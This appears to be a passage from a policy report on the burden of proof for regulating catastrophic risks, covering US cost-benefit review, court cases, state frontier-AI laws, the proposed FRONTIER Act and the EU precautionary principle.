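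Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, welcomed the decision as confirmation that TSCA is "not a zero-risk statute". Toxic-Free Future, a health group, replied that Congress had changed the law in 2016 so that the EPA could act against such chemicals. Congress did remove the words that defeated the first asbestos ban, but it kept "unreasonable", which left the Fifth Circuit room to demand a stronger case. The ruling binds only courts in that circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), although companies from elsewhere can often arrange to bring their challenges there.

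### Mercury from power stations

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an agency must consider costs under a law that, unlike TSCA, does not mention them. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power stations if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA based that finding on the health risks alone and considered costs only when it set the emission limits.

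It then estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only a small part of the benefit from lower toxic emissions, $4 million to $6 million a year. But the equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, which kill far more people, and including that benefit raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

The Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it is not rational, let alone "appropriate", to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits. The EPA therefore had to consider cost before deciding whether to regulate. The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis and did not decide whether the benefits of removing fine particles should count.

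All nine justices treated some attention to cost as the normal requirement. Kagan (2015), writing for the four dissenters in *Michigan v. EPA*, agreed that a rule would be unreasonable if the agency gave no thought to cost, unless Congress had told it not to. She quoted Justice Powell's similar view in the benzene case. The Court had held in the Cotton Dust case that Congress made such an exception for workplace toxins. In Kagan's view the EPA had met the cost requirement, because it had considered costs repeatedly over more than a decade and found that the rule might prevent 11,000 early deaths a year.

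The ratio of costs to benefits here depends almost entirely on which benefits are counted. If the benefits of reducing fine particles are left out, the rule cost at least 1,600 times as much as the benefits the EPA had given a dollar value. If they are included, the benefits were up to nine times the cost. An AI agency might face a similar choice. Tests for dangerous hacking ability could also reduce ordinary online fraud, and the agency would have good reason to count that reduction because it is much easier to value than preventing a catastrophe.

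### How the White House reviews a rule

Most important federal rules go through a cost-benefit review at the White House, whether or not the statute mentions costs. Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, contains the basic instructions. It covers "significant" rules, including any with an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year. As far as its statute allows, an agency may regulate only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. President Ronald Reagan's earlier order had required benefits to *outweigh* costs. Clinton's wording leaves more room for benefits that can't be given a dollar value, and the order states that some benefits are hard to quantify.

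The agency first drafts the rule and a regulatory analysis. The analysis explains why the rule is needed, describes what would happen without it, and compares the costs and benefits of the main alternatives. The agency then sends both documents to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which asks other departments for their views and normally has up to 90 days to finish its review.

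OIRA may clear the draft unchanged, negotiate changes with the agency, or return the draft with a written explanation. The agency may also withdraw the draft first. If OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the President can settle the dispute. Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it for comment, and the final version goes through the same review. Companies cannot sue an agency for breaking Order 12866, but courts can see the cost-benefit analysis because it becomes part of the rule's record. A serious mistake in the analysis can help a challenger show that the rule is arbitrary.

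*Circular A-4*, a White House guide, tells agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version recommends discounting future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. It also requires a formal numerical analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version that used 2% for most purposes, which gives more weight to future harm. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 brought back the 2003 version.

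The same order requires an agency to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from the repeals. It exempts rules that concern national security, and the White House can grant other exemptions. A rule against AI-assisted biological weapons might qualify for an exemption, although a consumer protection agency would find this harder to argue than the Department of Homeland Security would.

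In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended White House review of rules to independent agencies, whose heads have traditionally had some protection from dismissal by the President. These agencies include the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, either of which might regulate AI companies. Earlier presidents had mostly exempted independent agencies, so before the order Congress could have kept an AI rule out of White House review by assigning it to one of them.

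Agencies can also change what they count. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier estimates had implied too much precision. Reductions in fine particles had accounted for nearly all the benefits given a dollar value in the mercury rule. The EPA's concern about false precision is legitimate, but an uncertain benefit is still worth something, and it is easy to overlook when only the costs are stated in dollars.

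### Must the science be peer-reviewed?

Several federal policies deal with the quality of the science behind a rule, and opponents could cite them against an agency that relied on preprints.

The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000 as part of a spending bill, required the White House budget office to write guidelines on the quality and objectivity of the information that agencies publish. People affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it. But the act does not mention peer review, and in 2006 a federal appeals court held that it gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

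The budget office's 2004 peer-review bulletin also requires agencies to have "influential" scientific information peer-reviewed before they publish it. Stricter rules apply to assessments that could affect the economy by more than $500 million in a year. For those, the agency must normally use outside experts, name them and answer their report in writing. The example rule's effect is $1 billion a year, so the scientific assessment behind it would be in this category.

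The bulletin does not require every study an agency cites to have appeared in a journal. An agency could rely on preprints and on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests if outside experts reviewed its assessment of them. The bulletin exempts urgent health and safety information, and the head of an agency can waive or postpone the review for a compelling reason. It also says that nobody can enforce it in court.

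Executive Order 14303, from May 2025, calls for "gold standard science" and lists nine qualities it should have, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings, subject to exceptions for national security and confidential business information. Much of the AI evidence would meet these requirements poorly. For example, outsiders cannot easily repeat the Zero Energy test.

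The order also tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only if the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. Opponents of a catastrophe rule would quote this passage, but the agency could reply that its best estimate of a small risk is not an unlikely assumption.

None of these policies makes peer review a legal condition of issuing a rule. The 2004 bulletin comes closest, but only the executive branch can enforce it, for example by having OIRA return a draft that did not comply. A statute can give peer review more legal weight. Since 2016, TSCA has required the EPA to use the best available science and to consider how far others have verified or peer-reviewed it, though it does not exclude unreviewed evidence.

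### A break-even analysis of the example rule

*Circular A-4* suggests a break-even analysis for benefits that an agency cannot estimate. The agency calculates how large the benefit would have to be to equal the cost.

The calculation requires a dollar value for preventing a death. Agencies derive one from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Each agency sets its own figure. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, so $13 million is accurate enough for this section.

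Suppose the example rule costs $1 billion a year and would help to prevent a single kind of disaster. The benefit each year is the cut in the disaster's yearly probability multiplied by the value of preventing it. The rule therefore breaks even when

cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ (number of deaths × value per death).

For a disaster with 100,000 deaths, this is $1 billion ÷ $1.3 trillion, or about 0.08 percentage points.

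| Harm from one disaster | Value of preventing it | Cut in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | $13 billion | 7.7 percentage points (1 in 13) |
| $100 billion of damage, no deaths | $100 billion | 1 percentage point (1 in 100) |
| 10,000 deaths | $130 billion | 0.77 percentage points (1 in 130) |
| 100,000 deaths | $1.3 trillion | 0.08 percentage points (1 in 1,300) |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | 0.008 percentage points (1 in 13,000) |

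To justify the rule's cost by preventing disasters with 1,000 deaths, the agency would have to believe that one would otherwise happen at least every 13 years, even if the rule prevented all of them. If it prevented only half, they would have to happen about every six and a half years. Present evidence does not support such a rate. For disasters with 100,000 deaths, a rule that prevented half of them would be justified if the yearly risk were 1 in 650, which some experts would consider plausible.

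The two hypothetical disasters from the discussion of benzene show the same contrast. A 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths means ten expected deaths a year, worth $130 million, so a $1 billion rule would fail cost-benefit review even if it eliminated the risk. A 0.1% yearly chance of 34 million deaths means 34,000 expected deaths a year, worth $442 billion, so the same rule's benefits would exceed its cost if it removed even 0.25% of the risk.

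The example rule's two duties have very different costs. If testing accounted for $50 million of the $1 billion, a testing rule aimed at the 100,000-death disaster would break even if it cut the disaster's probability by only 1 in 26,000. But a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, so to claim any benefit for testing alone, the agency would have to explain what developers, customers or the government would do differently once they knew the result.

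**Lost innovation.** Delaying a model may cost more than complying with the rule. Suppose the rule delays a model by two months, and the model would have been worth $60 billion a year more to its users than the best one they already had. The delay costs them $10 billion, which raises the year's total to $11 billion and the break-even point for the 100,000-death disaster from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 120. The agency should count only the new model's added value over the old one, because users still have the old one. That added value is hard to estimate before release, so the rule's main cost may be nearly as uncertain as its benefit.

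The discount rate makes no difference if the costs and benefits fall in the same year, but it matters more if the government pays now to prevent a later disaster. If the government spends $1 billion today to prevent a disaster that would kill 100,000 people ten years from now, the break-even cut rises to 0.10 percentage points at a 3% annual discount rate and 0.15 at 7%. This change is modest compared with the uncertainty about the risk. Discounting had more influence in the asbestos case, where the court told the EPA to discount from the date of injury, which can come long after exposure.

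The official value of a life comes from people's attitudes to small risks to themselves, and multiplying it by 100,000 deaths ignores the wider damage from a disaster. Livermore (2022) adds in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that for a disaster that killed everyone, the sum would also leave out all future generations. Both omissions understate the benefit of prevention, so the true break-even points for the largest disasters are lower than those in the table.

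The government has used this method for a security rule. In the late 2000s it began requiring travellers entering by land from Canada or Mexico, including Americans, to carry a passport or another secure document. Nobody could say how many terrorist attacks this would prevent, so Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation used an insurance-industry model to estimate yearly US losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion. They calculated that the requirement would break even if it reduced those losses by 7% to 13%. If the real risk was half as large, the necessary reduction would double, to between 14% and 26%.

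That analysis needed an estimate of the total risk, and insurers had a model that could supply one. Nobody has a comparably tested model for AI catastrophes. A break-even analysis is still useful, because an agency does not need an exact probability if all the credible estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point. If experts disagreed about whether a $1 billion rule against the 100,000-death disaster would cut the yearly risk by 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, the rule would be justified at either figure. As with the sliding scale in *Ethyl*, the method does not settle the question if the estimates fall on both sides.

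### Does the review block rules against uncertain risks?

Critics of cost-benefit review argue that it works against rules on uncertain hazards. A company can give the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) a specific figure for its compliance costs, while the benefit is preventing a disaster that may never happen. Even an agency that expects its rule to pass review may spend years on the analysis or weaken the rule before submitting it.

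Livermore thinks that present methods could already justify many measures against catastrophic risks. He sees the problem instead in OIRA reviewing only what agencies decide to propose. If an agency does nothing about a danger, nobody has to calculate the cost of doing nothing. He proposes that OIRA lead a regular review of catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. The "prompt letters" that OIRA sent under President George W. Bush are a precedent. One, in 2001, urged the FDA to finish a rule on labelling trans fats, which the agency did two years later. Livermore admits that OIRA is already short of staff and would need more money for this work.

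Others think the review rarely stops a rule. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they submit and that OIRA returns fewer than 1%. Many analyses describe important benefits without quantifying them. Cass Sunstein, who led OIRA under President Barack Obama, has suggested that courts would accept a rule costing $600 million to prevent a financial crisis even if the agency had not quantified the benefits. A financial crisis is a good comparison for an AI disaster, since both are rare, very damaging and hard to predict.

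The low rates of withdrawal and return don't include rules that agencies weakened to get through review or never wrote. They do suggest that a rule the administration wants seldom fails because its benefits are unquantified. OIRA let the asbestos ban through, but the ban then failed in court under a statute with unusually strict wording.

Order 14192 is a more serious obstacle, because its ten-for-one requirement is based only on costs. Even if an agency showed that the example rule's benefits were hundreds of times its costs, it would still have to find $1 billion of savings in other rules, unless the White House granted an exemption. The order doesn't bind Congress, which could put the example rule into a statute without any cost-benefit analysis.

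## Frontier AI statutes and bills in the United States

The EPA lost its first asbestos ban after a court reviewed the evidence for it product by product. If Congress had passed the same ban as a statute, companies could not have challenged it that way, because a legislature does not normally need evidence for the laws it passes. California, New York and Illinois have used this freedom to pass laws about catastrophic risk from AI. Congress has several bills but no statute, so a federal agency seeking to regulate frontier models has to rely on laws written for other purposes.

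### How little a legislature has to prove

The leading case on this point, *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), is about cable television. A 1984 federal law required a company that wired several apartment blocks to one satellite dish to get a local franchise if the blocks had different owners, but not if they had the same owner. The agency that administered the law told a lower court that it knew of no good policy reason for the distinction. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". He suggested two possible reasons for the distinction and said it did not matter whether Congress had thought of either.

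This test, called rational-basis review, puts the burden of proof on the challenger, who must rule out every conceivable justification for the law. A legislature that passed the example rule would not have to show that models help novices make weapons, or that 10^26 operations is the right threshold. A developer could lose even after convincing the judge that the threshold was badly placed.

Laws that favour the industry get the same lenient treatment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Congress could rely on the estimate to override the state laws without checking any of those assumptions.

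### When a legislature needs evidence

Courts require much stronger proof when a law restricts speech because of its content. California banned the sale of violent video games to children, relying on psychologists' studies that linked the games to aggression. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because the studies showed correlation, not causation. The Court said that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

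An intermediate test applies to laws that restrict speech only as a side effect of pursuing another aim. The government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law does not burden much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used this test to uphold a law that required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or close it in the United States. Congress feared that China would use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. TikTok argued that this was unlikely, but the Court deferred to Congress's prediction, repeating an earlier statement that lawmakers must often forecast events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable".

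Nobody knows which test would apply to a rule against releasing an AI model. Courts have treated computer code as speech, but in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. The example rule also targets what a model can do, so the intermediate test is more likely to apply.

Disclosure laws raise a different problem, since the First Amendment also protects people from being forced to speak. A state may require a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. California cited this rule to defend requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. One international agency had classed glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, while the EPA and several other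 regulators disagreed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California could not make sellers carry the warning when the cancer risk was so disputed.

Scientific uncertainty therefore counted against the state, although it would not have mattered under rational-basis review. In 2024 the same court blocked a California law that made websites report on how their services might harm children, because the law forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could object to a duty to write about catastrophic risk on the same ground. A duty to publish test scores should be easier to defend, because a score is a fact even when experts disagree about what it means. Another California law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it during a challenge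 by Elon Musk's company xAI.

A court can also strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Iowa lost such a case in 1981 over a ban on 65-foot double-trailer lorries, because it could not show that they were more dangerous than the shorter lorries it allowed. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state AI rule would probably survive too, unless a developer could show, as the lorry companies did, that the safety benefit was close to zero.

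### Agencies with older statutes

To regulate frontier AI under an existing statute, an agency would first have to show that Congress had given it the power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide issues of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal.

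The doctrine can defeat a rule no matter how strong the evidence for it is. In 2021 OSHA ordered large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The order covered 84 million workers, and the government expected it to save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court suspended it because the workplace-safety act did not plainly authorise such a broad public-health measure, and said that weighing the lives saved was not the Court's job. Opponents of the example rule would similarly argue that no Congress before 2020 meant to let an agency decide which AI models people may use.

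The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might try to regulate frontier AI through its power to act against business practices that are "likely to cause substantial injury" to consumers. It once argued that a small chance of a very large injury is enough, in a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network. Nobody had shown that anyone misused the records. The Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order in 2016, doubting that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood, and later struck down the order for being too vague. If other courts adopted that narrower reading of "likely", the FTC would have to prove a higher probability of harm than the EPA had to prove for leaded petrol.

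The Commerce Department has invoked two other statutes, both of which exempt it from most ordinary rulemaking procedures. In September 2024 it proposed that companies report quarterly on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries the military depends on. The department argued that it had to know whether the defence industry could get models that were safe, reliable and protected from theft. It did not have to show that any model was dangerous. It never issued a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

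The department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went further by restricting exports of advanced chips to most countries and, for the first time, exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models. The department said such models could help adversaries develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyber-attacks. Export-control law exempts these rules from advance public comment and from the usual review for arbitrariness, so the department could rely on its own judgment about national security.

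The same exemptions made the rule easy to abandon. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department did not have to justify this decision in court, whereas the traffic-safety agency had to when it cancelled its airbag rule. The department still uses these exemptions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

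A voluntary scheme avoids questions of proof. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The government can offer a review without a finding of risk, but it cannot use the order to make a developer accept one or withhold a model that does badly.

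### The state laws

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. No court would have required the analysis he wanted under rational-basis review, so he was asking for more evidence than the Constitution requires.

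Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their work became the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which the legislature drew on for SB 53. Newsom signed that bill in 2025. New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but they agreed to drop the ban before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act.

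| Measure | Harm it covers | Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Yes | Replaced before it took effect |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | No | In force since January 2026 |
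| RAISE Act, final version | Follows SB 53 | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The incident must be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
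- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on whether it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, for the heavier duties, on whether its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They apply whether or not the model poses a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk only determines what the developer must write about. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report a summary of its assessments when it releases a model. If California sues, it must prove that the developer failed to publish, made false statements or broke its own plan, but it does not have to prove that a model is dangerous.

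The ban in SB 1047 would have required proof of an "unreasonable risk". The Toxic Substances Control Act uses the same phrase, and the Fifth Circuit has struck down two EPA rules under that act, including the first asbestos ban. California's lawyers would have had to argue over what the phrase meant with little evidence on how often models cause harm.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

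No court appears to have ruled on any of these three laws, but the administration has opposed state AI laws. In December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement in which it claims that federal law already overrides some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law, but Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. The White House stopped a frontier AI bill in Utah by sending a senator a letter that called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

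An act of Congress can override a state law, but an executive order alone cannot. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the suspension made it harmful overall.

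### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Of the leading proposals, only this one specifies in detail what the government must show before it can stop a model.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk copies most of California's, including "foreseeable and material", but changes the part about weapons. It requires the model's help to be "not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. The bill also excludes information already available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore argue that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not that a rival's model provides them.

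The bill does not say how probable a "material" risk has to be. Courts have interpreted the same word in securities law, where companies must tell investors about material events. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material depends on both the probability of the merger and its size. A court that applied this test to the bill would get a sliding scale like the one in the leaded petrol case.

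The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now but the disaster could be years away, which leaves "imminent" with almost no effect. A developer would argue that Congress must have intended the word to have some effect, and that an emergency power should be used only in emergencies. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide between these readings without deferring to the Secretary.

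In the first of two stages, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

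The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but the phrase has a meaning in federal contracting. An agency may suspend a company from government work on adequate evidence of misconduct, which means enough to support a reasonable belief. Excluding the company for years requires a preponderance of the evidence. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act. If it kept to this reading, the Secretary could stop a model for some weeks without showing that the risk is more likely than not to exist.

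A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer waits until the tenth day to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to replace the provisional order with a final one. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for it. It lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. The developer could therefore lose its model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to look at the evidence again.

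Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary and capricious, the same test that the lead rule passed. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison.

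The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The President could no longer use an old emergency statute for that purpose. Export controls would probably remain legal if they were based on other grounds, such as competition with China.

**Outside assessors.** The largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. In the discussion of break-even analysis, a new model was worth $60 billion a year to its users and a disaster with 100,000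 deaths cost $1.3 trillion. At those values, the model would pass until the yearly chance of disaster reached about 4.6%. The test would also weigh benefits to the model's users against harm to people who may never have used it.

A bad assessment would not stop a release. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report and explain within 14 days what it was doing about the recommendations. If the assessor thought the risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Developers would have the same time to report safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm. The government would therefore learn about many small failures but could act only on very large dangers. The reports could still help it estimate how often models escape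 control, which is among the evidence a regulator now lacks.

**State laws.** The July text forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. But an outright ban on releasing dangerous models does not clearly fall into any of the three categories, so a state might still be able to forbid a dangerous release but not to require the test that would reveal the danger. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties as compelled speech, the limits on state law might remain in force, because the bill does not specify what happens to the rest if one part is struck down.

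### The November revisions and the rival bills

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Nothing in these accounts suggests that she has changed what the Secretary must find to issue an emergency order.

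Other proposals would require different proof:

- **AI Kill Switch Act.** Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The government would have to prove what had caused a harm but would not have to estimate a risk. That is easier to prove, but the proof comes too late for the first victims. The bill would also require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and that duty would apply before any incident.
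- **SAFE AI Act.** Two proposals share this name. Senator Mark Warner's would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software meant to get round their safety controls. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the other in November.
- **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** This bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is the closest to the example rule's duty to test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before they could release a model. The department would not have to find a risk first.
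- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Their definition relies on capabilities, such as being able to get into secured systems without permission. The UK's hacking tests suggest that some current models have that ability, so the definition's other criteria would largely determine how far the ban reached.

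None of these is law in December 2026. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 more votes there and 11 more in the Senate.

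### The example rule on each route

| Route | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Act of Congress | A conceivable reason for the rule. If releasing a model counts as speech, a real danger and a rule not much broader than necessary |
| State law | The same, plus a safety benefit that the burden on interstate trade does not clearly exceed, and no federal statute in the way |
| FTC rule under its present statute | Clear authority from Congress, and that substantial injury to consumers is likely |
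| Export controls | The department's own judgment about national security, but only for exports and not for release to Americans |
| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Adequate evidence at the hearing, then a written finding, that one developer's model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

If Congress passed the rule and a court applied the intermediate speech test, the half on hacking would probably survive, because the Zero Energy and Hugging Face break-ins show that the danger is more than conjecture. The half on biological weapons would depend more on how far the court deferred to Congress. The TikTok decision suggests that the court would defer a good deal on national security, even though a laboratory trial found no significant help for novices. Under the strict test from the video-game case, the biological half would probably fail because of that trial.

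A developer could also reasonably argue that the duty to withhold is too broad, because it keeps the model from everyone when limiting release to vetted customers might be enough. Congress could address this by letting developers release a model to those customers while they improve its safeguards. The duty to test restricts less speech and should be easier to defend, particularly if the evaluator reports to the government and the developer does not have to publish an opinion about its own model.

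The FRONTIER Act would not put the example rule into effect. The example rule puts the burden of proof on the developer once a model scores above the set level, while the bill leaves it with the Secretary, who must make a case against the model and make it again every 90 days. The Commerce official in charge of AI security could set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, which must already cover outside assessment, and might use that power to require tests like those in the example rule. Using it to set a score that blocks release would be harder. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a developer would cite the major questions doctrine against a broad reading.

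Even an act of Congress would soon raise questions of evidence. The rule needs a test and a score, and the UK's hacking tests show that a test can go out of date within months. Congress would probably leave both to an agency, which would have to explain each new score on a written record, send the rule through White House review and defend it in court. How much the agency had to prove would depend on the wording of the statute. A "significant risk" standard would require it to show such a risk before regulating, as OSHA has had to do since the benzene case, while "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" would let it act on the kind of evidence that the EPA had about lead.

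## The precautionary principle in the EU courts: antibiotics, pesticides and a fuel additive

In the United States, how much a regulator has to prove depends mostly on the wording of each statute. The European Union also has detailed statutes, but its courts read them in light of the precautionary principle, a general rule that lets authorities take protective measures before anyone has fully demonstrated that a risk is real and serious. Courts have usually upheld measures based on the principle, but they have set conditions on its use, and some measures have failed to meet them.

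The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, pass them. The Commission then adopts most of the detailed measures under those laws. A company that challenges a measure usually starts in the General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, and can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

### From the environment to public health

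The principle comes from Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which EU environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle". The treaty does not define it. Article 191(3) requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting.

Two other articles require a high level of protection without mentioning precaution. Article 114(3) applies to the Commission's proposals for single-market laws on health, safety, the environment and consumers, and requires the Commission to consider new scientific developments. Article 168(1) requires a high level of human health protection in all EU policies.

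The courts extended the principle to health during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. In March 1996 British scientific advisers said that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new fatal brain disease in people. The Commission banned exports of British beef, and the United Kingdom sued. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld the ban, holding that EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a health risk are fully apparent. It relied on the treaty's environmental article, which lists the protection of human health among its aims.

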